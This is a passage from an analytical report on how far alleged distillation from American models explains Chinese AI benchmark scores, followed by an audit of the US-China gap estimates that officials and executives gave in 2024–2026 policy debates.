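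A company choosing an assistant can ignore the hidden models and use the lag between public ones, because it can only buy what is on sale. Someone judging whether AI is speeding up AI research needs the date the researchers got the model, when it could start helping them. For a hospital worried about hackers, the important date for K3.1 Pro is 4 November, when anyone could download it and run it without a company being able to monitor them.

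## How far distillation from US models explains Chinese scores

In 2026 US officials attributed much of Chinese developers' progress in matching American models to distillation, which means training on those models' outputs. They made two claims about distillation that are easy to confuse.

In April a White House memo stated that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). The memo added that such models can still perform comparably on select benchmarks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. If that is right, distillation raises scores more than ability, and the real gap between US and Chinese models is wider than the tests show.

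In September three US security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. A model built this way may be as capable as its scores indicate, but the scores would still be a poor guide to what its developer could do alone.

If a distilled model does as well on unfamiliar work as on benchmarks, its scores don't overstate its ability, but its developer may still have needed an American model to build it.

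### What the student model learns from

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original method, from 2015, the teacher gives a probability for every word that could come next, and the student learns to match those probabilities. Customers of Claude or GPT see only the finished text, so they train the student to predict that text instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* favors the term "synthetic data" for this text and describes such data as arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

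The simplest material for distillation is the teacher's final answers, which show the student what a good answer looks like but not how the teacher found it. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, including dead ends and checks. It is more valuable for training than the answer alone, so American companies usually hide it or show only a summary. A record of an agent at work also includes the commands the model gave, what the computer returned and what the model tried next. The student can learn from this record how to recover from a mistake.

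The teacher can also score answers the student writes itself, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The student isn't copying the teacher's text, so it may find methods the teacher never used, but it still depends on the teacher's scores.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Chinese companies used Claude in most of these ways. According to the report, Alibaba collected reasoning traces from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Xiaomi reran its users' coding sessions through Claude, and Z.ai had Claude write tasks and filter training data. Some of the alleged use was closer to programming help than to distillation. For example, the report says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, which makes a company more productive without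 adding Claude's answers to its model's training data.

### The 2023 result: style without substance

The idea that distilled models look better than they are goes back to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande and colleagues (2023). They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and coding, however, this training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except where the training examples closely resembled the test. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but little of its knowledge. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

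People can still miss this kind of difference when they vote on models' answers. Epoch AI notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI distilled, only about 56% of the time. Arena's voters would have preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one at the same rate in March 2026. GPT-5-mini does quite a bit worse than GPT-5 on some other benchmarks, particularly those that test recall of facts. The matching percentages don't show that the Chinese model was distilled.

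### What reasoning traces changed

Two years later, distillation was raising scores on tests that nobody can pass on style. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. Epoch AI lists the results for the ones built on Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
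| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student was only 13 points behind its teacher on MATH, but it was 51 points behind on the harder AIME and scored not far above guessing on GPQA. Part of what looks like inflated ability in a distilled model is therefore the ceiling effect, which harder questions can reveal even if they are public.

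The 32-billion-parameter student is more impressive, scoring 72.6% on the same AIME papers. At that size, training on R1's examples helped more than extensive reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's examples, and it scored 47%.

Distillation can require very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. With a further technique that makes the model think for longer, its score rose from 27% to 57% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 49% to 60% on GPQA Diamond.

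A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen probably already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned from Gemini to work at length and check its work. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li et al., 2025) tested something close to this. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered the student model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, whereas scrambling the order of the steps lowered it much more. The student mostly learned a way of working from the teacher, so the gain is real, but the student's developer had already supplied most of the ability.

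### Does the ability carry over?

The best evidence that distilled models are overrated comes from experiments on small models with narrow training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that had improved at maths had gained little in other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B on maths problems in two ways. The version trained with reinforcement learning improved in other subjects too, while the version trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions often got worse at tasks outside maths.

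That result suggests how distillation could distort a comparison between countries. If Chinese companies imitated American solutions to familiar kinds of problem, and American companies relied more on reinforcement learning, Chinese models' scores would drop more than American models' scores on unfamiliar work. But the experiment used only maths, while the campaigns that Anthropic describes covered coding, data analysis, tool use and general reasoning. Anthropic reports that in its own research a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. It hasn't published the experiment, and it wants governments to act against distillation, so this is weaker evidence than a published experiment that others can repeat. Both findings could be true, because broad examples may teach a general method that narrow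 ones don't.

Results for full-sized Chinese models don't show a clear penalty. GLM-5.2's score fell no more than Opus 4.8's between CAISI's public and private programming tests. Epoch AI is right that it is hard to fit ability into a much smaller model, and that small distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks. But Kimi K3 has around three trillion parameters, and a weakness found in a 14-billion-parameter model may be much less serious at that size.

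GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a model that may have gained a real ability from US models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public data on software flaws before the model's release, had another American company's top model solve them, and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. GLM-5.3 then did about twice as well as its predecessor at building attacks. If Anthropic's account is accurate, GLM-5.3 got some of its hacking ability from an American model, but that doesn't make the ability less dangerous.

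A Chinese model could also score higher if its developer passed the test questions to an American model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It doesn't claim that this affected any published result, and testers can rule it out by running the downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Relaying requests also couldn't explain the popularity of Chinese models. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Even at a generous 25,000 tokens each, that would be about 7.5 billion tokens, while Chinese models were processing more than 60 trillion a week on OpenRouter by September.

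### The allegations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation, claiming after R1's release that DeepSeek had obtained reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. TechInformed reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories in a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026. Just Security thinks the memo corroborates what Anthropic published 11 days later.

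Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first counts, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba in June. The September disclosure was larger still. The last column of the table is a rough conversion from exchanges to tokens, using the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects suggests.

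| Company | Disclosed | Period covered | Exchanges | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | not given | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | not given | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
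| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4–10 billion |

The rows don't add up to a total, because Alibaba's two periods overlap. They are also no basis for ranking the companies by effort, because the periods differ in length. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges came in two weeks, a daily rate more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also sees only exchanges with Claude, while the US agencies allege that Chinese companies targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok as well.

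*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives an outdated headline count of 44.8 million exchanges by four companies. That count comes from the February and June disclosures. The September figures alone total about 190 million.

Interconnects concluded from the February counts that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter for V4, the flagship DeepSeek released in April. That was probably right, but it may not hold for V4.1 Flash, which came out in September, after the July exchanges. DeepSeek credited much of that model's performance to better training data, which could have come from Claude, DeepSeek's own models or human experts. The company's technical report isn't enough to tell which.

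Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, with some corroboration from other firms. Outsiders can't check the records. Anthropic's commercial and political interests are a reason for some caution about its counts, though inventing them would be a considerable risk for the company. It is even less clear how much the exchanges improved the models. Anthropic claims in its February post that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no before-and-after scores to support this.

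### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The ministry gave more detailed objections in an earlier statement, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. It complained that there was no actual evidence, pointed to the very short intervals between American and Chinese releases, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes the tension between denying distillation and calling it normal.

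The accused companies have said less. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter, and Chen and Zhang (2026) also got no comment from it for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later Anthropic named SenseTime too. A centre at Fudan University saw the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about Chinese open-source models. The centre may be right about the motive, but that is not evidence about whether the exchanges took place.

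During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by other companies' AI.

The most heated dispute was over Kimi K3. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build the model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked in a post, covered by Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record.

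Xia's dates are slightly wrong. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic disabled it after the US government imposed restrictions on 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. That still left Moonshot less than three weeks of access, far too little to build K3 from scratch. It may have been enough to gather examples for the last stage of training, which can be short. Anthropic says MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

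Anthropic's September report only partly supports Kratsios's claim. It attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but in the period it describes most closely, the vast majority of the requests went to Opus rather than Fable. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes in any detail was by Z.ai, which abandoned it. The evidence that Moonshot learned from Opus is therefore stronger than the evidence that it copied Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who thought evidence for any distillation was lacking and pointed to K3's own technical innovations. They spoke two months before Anthropic published its figures.

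K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on most of the tests in Moonshot's launch table. This doesn't rule out distillation, because a distilled model sometimes outscores the model it learned from. Interconnects cites a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to distilling Opus well.

### How much text was it?

The alleged amounts are huge compared with published training sets. DeepSeek's examples from R1 came to about four billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion tokens of this kind. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. Taken at face value, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would be 75 to 190 times the size of the Olmo 3 set.

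Those multiples are almost certainly too high. When a model works as an agent, each new request usually includes all the earlier text in the session. Suppose a session has 50 requests, and each adds 1,000 new tokens. The average request is then about 25,000 tokens long, the top of Interconnects' range, but only 1,000 of them are new. If all of Alibaba's exchanges were like that, they would contain about 150 billion tokens of new text instead of 3.8 trillion. Even 150 billion is more than seven times the Olmo 3 set.

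Some of the new text would not be worth training on, either. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over one ten-day period were for cleaning up reasoning traces that Z.ai had already collected. Even good examples can fail to help, and Interconnects describes many cases in which a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. Using Claude transcripts to improve a model is therefore itself a research problem.

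The s1 experiment suggests that the number of exchanges did not limit how much distillation could raise scores. A thousand traces roughly doubled a model's AIME score, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times that many. But s1 started with a model that had not learned to reason at length. The Chinese flagships of 2026 already had, so another million traces could improve their scores only slightly. No one has published a measurement of that gain.

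### What distillation might be worth

Epoch AI has made the most careful estimate, though it calls its evidence patchy. Qwen models trained on R1's examples reached a given GPQA score with several times less initial training, and a given MATH score with at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI found such a large difference between the two tests suspicious. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it could account for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces Chinese developers' tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold.

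If the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a company that lost this twofold to threefold saving would need six to nine and a half months of ordinary progress to make it up. China's average lag of seven months might then have been 13 to 17 months without distillation.

This estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. It assumes that distillation makes all of a company's computing two or three times as productive, although most of Epoch AI's evidence concerns small models. It also assumes that the company couldn't replace Claude's outputs with those of another model, such as its own. Interconnects doubts that distillation was crucial to Chinese companies' achievements, or that its effect on the lag would be easy to detect.

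His main reason is reinforcement learning. To learn by trial and error, a model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and another model's text can't replace them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, this way without any worked examples. It used simple rules to check the final answers, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. That improvement didn't come from an American model's reasoning, whatever the base model had absorbed from the web.

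Reinforcement learning can still depend on American models. A company needs tasks, simulated environments and ways to score attempts, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi used Claude for some of these. A Chinese model could learn entirely from its own attempts at problems that Claude wrote, with Claude also grading the attempts. Even with a count of the exchanges with Claude, it would be hard to say what share of the resulting skill is Chinese.

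American developers distil as well. OpenAI's mini models and Anthropic's Sonnet were partly distilled from the companies' larger models, and Interconnects says frontier companies keep some models in-house to produce training data. If distillation itself inflated scores, some American scores would be inflated too. Epoch AI also mentions, without endorsing them, rumours that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models. Open weights make such borrowing easy, and the measured lag doesn't account for it in either direction.

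### Tests that might settle it

One proposed test is whether Chinese progress sped up as the alleged distillation grew. SCSP read the Epoch Capabilities Index as showing a gap of about nine points in November 2025, and its later figures for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are five points apart. Since the best American models were gaining about 14 points a year, Chinese models must have improved roughly 1.4 times as fast over the eight months between the two comparisons.

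The timing is weaker evidence over a longer period. By the same reading, the gap was three points in January 2025 and had tripled by November, even though the US agencies date the campaigns to late 2024. The faster progress since then may also be overstated, because SCSP estimated the earlier figures by eye from a chart and the July comparison came just after the best Chinese release, when the gap is narrowest. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

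Comparing Chinese companies with each other may be more informative. If distillation from Claude were decisive, the companies that used it most should have the best models. Alibaba had more than six times as many recorded exchanges as Moonshot from May to July, but Moonshot's K3 came closest to the American frontier that summer. ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, isn't among the companies that Anthropic or the US agencies named. This suggests that Chinese companies can get near the frontier without large-scale distillation, though ByteDance may have escaped detection or used other models. The Verge reported in 2023 that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's models in early work on its own models.

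Researchers can also look for traces of the teacher model in the student's writing. Some models overuse the same words and phrases, and a family tree built from these patterns suggests that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. This method can identify which models' text a developer used, perhaps by accident from the web, but it can't measure how much skill the student gained from that text.

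The most useful test began in autumn 2026. Anthropic had made Claude summarise its reasoning and added further protections with Fable 5.1, and in October it reported that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data (EconoTimes also describes this as a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens). If Claude's reasoning was essential to Chinese progress, that progress should now slow.

That is unlikely to show up immediately, because companies still have the transcripts they collected earlier and can turn to other teacher models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and did well, but Moonshot could have gathered its training data months before.

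Chips became harder to get at about the same time, but if Chinese progress slows, the skills most affected might help distinguish the two causes. A chip shortage should hold back nearly everything, including knowledge of obscure facts, which depends heavily on a model's size and initial training. Losing Claude's outputs should most harm the skills that the campaigns targeted, such as long programming tasks and tool use. If Chinese models kept pace on factual recall in 2027 but fell further behind in agentic coding, that would be good evidence that they had depended on distillation from US models.

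## What the gap figures in the 2024–2025 policy debates measured

CAISI published its first comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025, and Epoch AI launched its combined index a month later. By then American politicians and executives had been quoting figures for the gap for well over a year, and their estimates of the US lead ranged from three years to almost nothing. None of the statements in the table came with a benchmark score or an Arena rating.

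| Speaker | Date | The gap | Evidence offered | What the speaker argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | 7 May 2024 | "two or three years probably" | None | Regulation holds Europe back; China lacks chips |
| Eric Schmidt | 18 November 2024 | The US is falling behind | China's chips, electricity and subsidies | Being first matters, even by months |
| OpenAI | 13 March 2025 | "not wide and is narrowing" | DeepSeek-R1 | Override state AI laws; keep export controls |
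| Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese start-up 01.AI | March 2025 | "probably three months" in some core technologies | DeepSeek's training methods | Sanctions also pushed Chinese companies to innovate |
| House China committee, quoting an unnamed executive | 16 April 2025 | "closer to three months" | None | Expand export controls |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | 30 April 2025 | "very, very close" | None for models; he pointed to Huawei | Loosen export rules |
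| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 8 May 2025 | "not a huge amount of time" | None | Avoid prior approval of AI models |
| Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | 8 May 2025 | "a close race" | None | Export more American AI |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | 10 June 2025 | "Maybe they're 3-6 months" | None | Avoid excessive regulation |

### Eric Schmidt's two or three years

Schmidt, whose think tank SCSP later made its own estimates of the gap, gave his first figure in a television interview. *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok* (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024) quotes him calling a lead of that size "an eternity". He thought China was struggling because it lacked chips but was ready to win if it got them.

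Schmidt's two-year figure is hard to reconcile with the release dates. GPT-4 was not yet 14 months old when he spoke, and a Chinese model came within a point of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in May or June 2024, depending on which version of the scores is used. If China had been two years behind, its best models would have been no better than American models from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

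Schmidt may have meant that China would need two or three years to catch up with the American models of the day. That was also wrong, because DeepSeek-R1 outperformed all of them less than nine months later. He may also have been thinking of the whole industry, including chips, where the American lead was longer.

By November he had changed his mind. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported him telling a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, though the closest direct quotation is a remark about "how we screwed up in this area". In an undated Bloomberg interview about his new book, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said that a meeting had convinced him China was two to two and a half years behind, but that new Chinese models had then proved him wrong. He named Alibaba's Qwen and one that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's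 Hunyuan. He called China's progress over six months "remarkable", according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

On Epoch AI's revised scores, China's lag fell from 15 months to about three in June 2024. Schmidt was right that the US lead had shrunk, but he overstated it in May. He probably understated it in November, since OpenAI had released o1-preview in September and no Chinese model matched it until R1 came out in January 2025.

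### An unnamed executive's three months

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated DeepSeek in early 2025. The executive summary of its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), opens with a quotation from a "U.S. AI Executive", who complained that some people in the industry claimed an 18-month lead when the truth was "closer to three months". The committee didn't name the executive or give a measurement for either number.

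The executive was probably right to reject 18 months, since the longest lag in Epoch AI's series is 14 months. Three months is plausible if R1 is treated as equal to OpenAI's first reasoning models, because it came out 46 days after the full version of o1 and a little over four months after o1-preview. But it isn't clear whether the executive was making this comparison, making a different one, or speaking from general impressions. It also isn't clear whether the executive's company stood to gain from the committee's recommendations.

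The committee had better evidence for a short lag than the line it opened with. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek, not an American rival, was the first company to deploy a copy of OpenAI's reasoning models. Outsiders can check that claim against the deployment dates.

Other evidence in the report makes the three-month lag harder to interpret. The House Select Committee on the CCP judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, and cited an estimate that the company had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. If both are right, DeepSeek achieved the short lag with American outputs and American hardware, so the lag doesn't show how far behind the company would be without them. The committee needed to know that to judge the effect of cutting them off.

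### David Sacks's three to six months

Sacks gave the most influential figure at an Amazon event in Washington, where he said China was only three to six months behind the US in AI. Alper (2025), in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, also reported his warning that too much regulation could damage American innovation. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that a year earlier people had held the "misguided view or fallacy" that the American lead was big enough for the country to do more or less as it liked.

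The White House then narrowed the claim. Sacks had meant only AI models, and Chinese chips were still one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Many people who repeated "three to six months behind in AI" left out this distinction.

Sacks gave no source for the range. The security company Recorded Future had published the same range for models a month earlier, in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (8 May 2025). Sacks may have taken it from there or arrived at it himself. Recorded Future drew a calmer conclusion, that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030.

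Later releases allow a rough check of Sacks's estimate. When he spoke, OpenAI's o3 had been available for eight weeks. On Epoch AI's index, a Chinese model came within a point of o3 in November 2025, about five months after the speech, and another beat it in January 2026, more than seven months after. His estimate was therefore accurate if coming within a point counts as catching up, but slightly too short if catching up requires a higher score. Both lags fall outside his range if they are counted from o3's release instead of the speech.

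That estimate held up fairly well, considering it was qualified with "maybe". A year later, after Sacks had left the White House, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that he put the American lead at six to nine months. By his own estimates the lead had grown, but Axios still presented the new figure as a sign of how little time the United States had.

### One gap, several conclusions

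OpenAI drew the most conclusions from a small gap. In its submission to the White House, the company's vice-president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), recommended that the federal government shield AI companies from state laws on frontier models, citing 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. He also recommended export controls, a ban on Huawei chips in countries that side with the United States, and freedom to train on copyrighted material. He justified nearly all of these recommendations by competition with China.

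His evidence was R1, which he called "at best on par" with several American models. R1 could show that the American lead was small, but showing that it "is narrowing" requires measurements from at least two dates. Stanford HAI's Arena figures, available a few weeks later, were better evidence of narrowing because they put the lead at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025.

In July 2025, those figures led Russell Wald, Stanford HAI's executive director, to tell a conference in Singapore that China would surpass the United States within a year if the trend continued. Fortune's *AI keeps getting more powerful* (2025) has the transcript. A straight line through the two Arena figures puts the gap at zero in May 2025, two months before he spoke, so the trend had arguably already broken. By March 2026, Stanford HAI's figure for the American lead was 2.7%.

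Kai-Fu Lee told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in others, according to The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* (2025). The headline gave only the three-month figure. Lee called American sanctions a "double edged sword" because they had forced Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. Three weeks later, the House committee used the same figure to make almost the opposite point, in a report that asked for more sanctions.

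Jensen Huang wanted fewer export controls. He told reporters that China was "not behind", then that it was "right behind us". King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, note that he singled out Huawei, so he was at least partly talking about chips. The White House would soon estimate that China was one to two years behind in chips. Three weeks after his remarks to reporters, Huang said that "export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Nvidia had lost sales because of the controls, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to want more evidence than his word.

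At the Senate hearing on 8 May, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked four executives how close China was. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), each answered about something different, and none gave a number. Altman talked about models and said it was "very hard to say", though earlier that morning he had said he was proud that America was leading "so significantly". Lisa Su of the chip company AMD talked about chips, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave about data centres and power, and Smith about which country's technology the rest of the world would adopt.

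Cruz next asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before companies could release AI models. Altman said it would be "disastrous", and the other three broadly agreed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the executives as urging a hands-off approach. But under later questioning Altman also said self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". Senator Brian Schatz pointed out that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style prior approval.

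### If the figures are right, do the conclusions follow?

The argument that a small lead justifies less regulation depends on how much a rule would shorten the lead, as well as on the size of the lead. Suppose that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. A review that delays every American release by 30 days then shortens the lead by a month in total, provided developers keep working on the next model during the review. A rule that makes American research 10% slower shortens the lead by 1.2 months every year.

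| American lead | Lead after a 30-day review | Time until a 10% slowdown uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 5 months | 5 years |
| 24 months | 23 months | 20 years |

The size of the lead matters because a country three months ahead has much less room for a mistake than one two years ahead. But a short review shortens even a small lead only slightly, while a rule that permanently slows research eventually eliminates any lead. Sacks, OpenAI and the Senate witnesses argued from the size of the lead without estimating how much any particular rule would shorten it. A rule could also protect the lead, for example by requiring companies to guard their models against theft.

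The gap figures do not show how large the gap would have been without export controls. Huang inferred from a small gap that the controls had failed. The House committee and OpenAI, like Amodei in his essay on DeepSeek, treated a small gap as a reason to have them. A lag of three months is compatible with both conclusions. The controls caused all of that lag if China would otherwise have drawn level, and none of it if China would have been three months behind anyway.

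DeepSeek was also a poor test of strict controls. According to the breakdown the committee cited, 40,000 of DeepSeek's 60,000 chips were H20s and H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the rules then in force. Their use in a successful model is evidence that the early rules were loose, but only weak evidence about what tighter rules would do.

How people judge the gap also depends on the lead they expected. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) reported the view of the Washington think tank CSIS that expecting a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic. A lead of several months is disappointing by that standard but not a collapse, while someone who had expected the controls to keep China three years behind would call it a failure.

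A large gap is no better as evidence that the chip controls worked. Schmidt thought that restricting hardware had "worked for a while", and in May 2024 he had mentioned China's chip shortage along with the American lead. But the United States was already ahead before the first broad controls of October 2022, so its lead in 2024 could date from before them.

The last of these arguments, which Sacks called a fallacy, is that a large lead leaves time for caution. It is sound if the estimate of the lead is right, since a country two years ahead can delay six months and stay ahead. But a government that relied on Schmidt's May 2024 estimate of two or three years would have planned for time it didn't have. It would have been safer to ask how quickly the estimate could change, since Schmidt's changed completely in six months.

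Small leads may also matter more than they seem to. Schmidt argued at Harvard that a lead of "a few months" could grow if AI began doing scientific research, because the leader's AI would speed up its next advance. A three-month lead could be decisive if he is right, but otherwise it may matter very little, since the follower gets the same capability three months later. The size of the current gap is not evidence either way. In the same talk, Schmidt proposed that the two countries agree never to let AI systems launch military attacks, so he evidently didn't think a close race ruled out cooperation.

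### The AI Action Plan and the government's own tests

The US government had a measurement during the debates of early 2025 but didn't publish it. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department kept the results internal for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

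In its March submission, OpenAI had asked the government to compare American AI with that of rivals and to check foreign models for back doors and "malign influence". The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to a letter by Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, the White House used the plan to tell CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

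That instruction concerns propaganda, and following it wouldn't measure the gap, because a model can repeat the party's line whether it is two months or two years behind. CAISI understood its tasks under the plan to also include comparing the capabilities of American and Chinese systems, and its first DeepSeek report covered both propaganda and capabilities.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarized that report by saying DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which fits the report's software and hacking tests better than its exam-style questions. Less than four months earlier Sacks, who worked for the same administration, had called the contest "a very close race". Each could defend his description, but Sacks was arguing against regulation at home, while Lutnick was promoting American products over Chinese ones.

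Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, the one subject the instruction names, in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. He also asked why CAISI had lost two leaders since April and whether officials had blocked some of its reports. He twice put the lag at three to six months, citing only "some experts". CAISI had estimated it that year at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2.

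### The reactions to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 set off the first big reaction of 2026. Axios reported that the model matched the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI's tests a few weeks later put it clearly behind Opus 4.8 at programming. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, doubted even then that China had the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume that China had no better models in private.

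Estimates of the US lead shrank again after Kimi K3 came out in July. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". That roughly matches K3's lag on Artificial Analysis' main index, but on Epoch AI's index the lag was four to six months. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow.

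Accounts of a rapid collapse in the gap also depend on their starting points. Chow mentions experts who thought the United States was three or more years ahead in late 2022. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) starts from a gap of "up to five years". Neither supports its starting figure with a measurement, and both figures are at least double the longest lag in Epoch AI's series. Much of the reported fall from years to weeks therefore comes from comparing early guesses with later scores.

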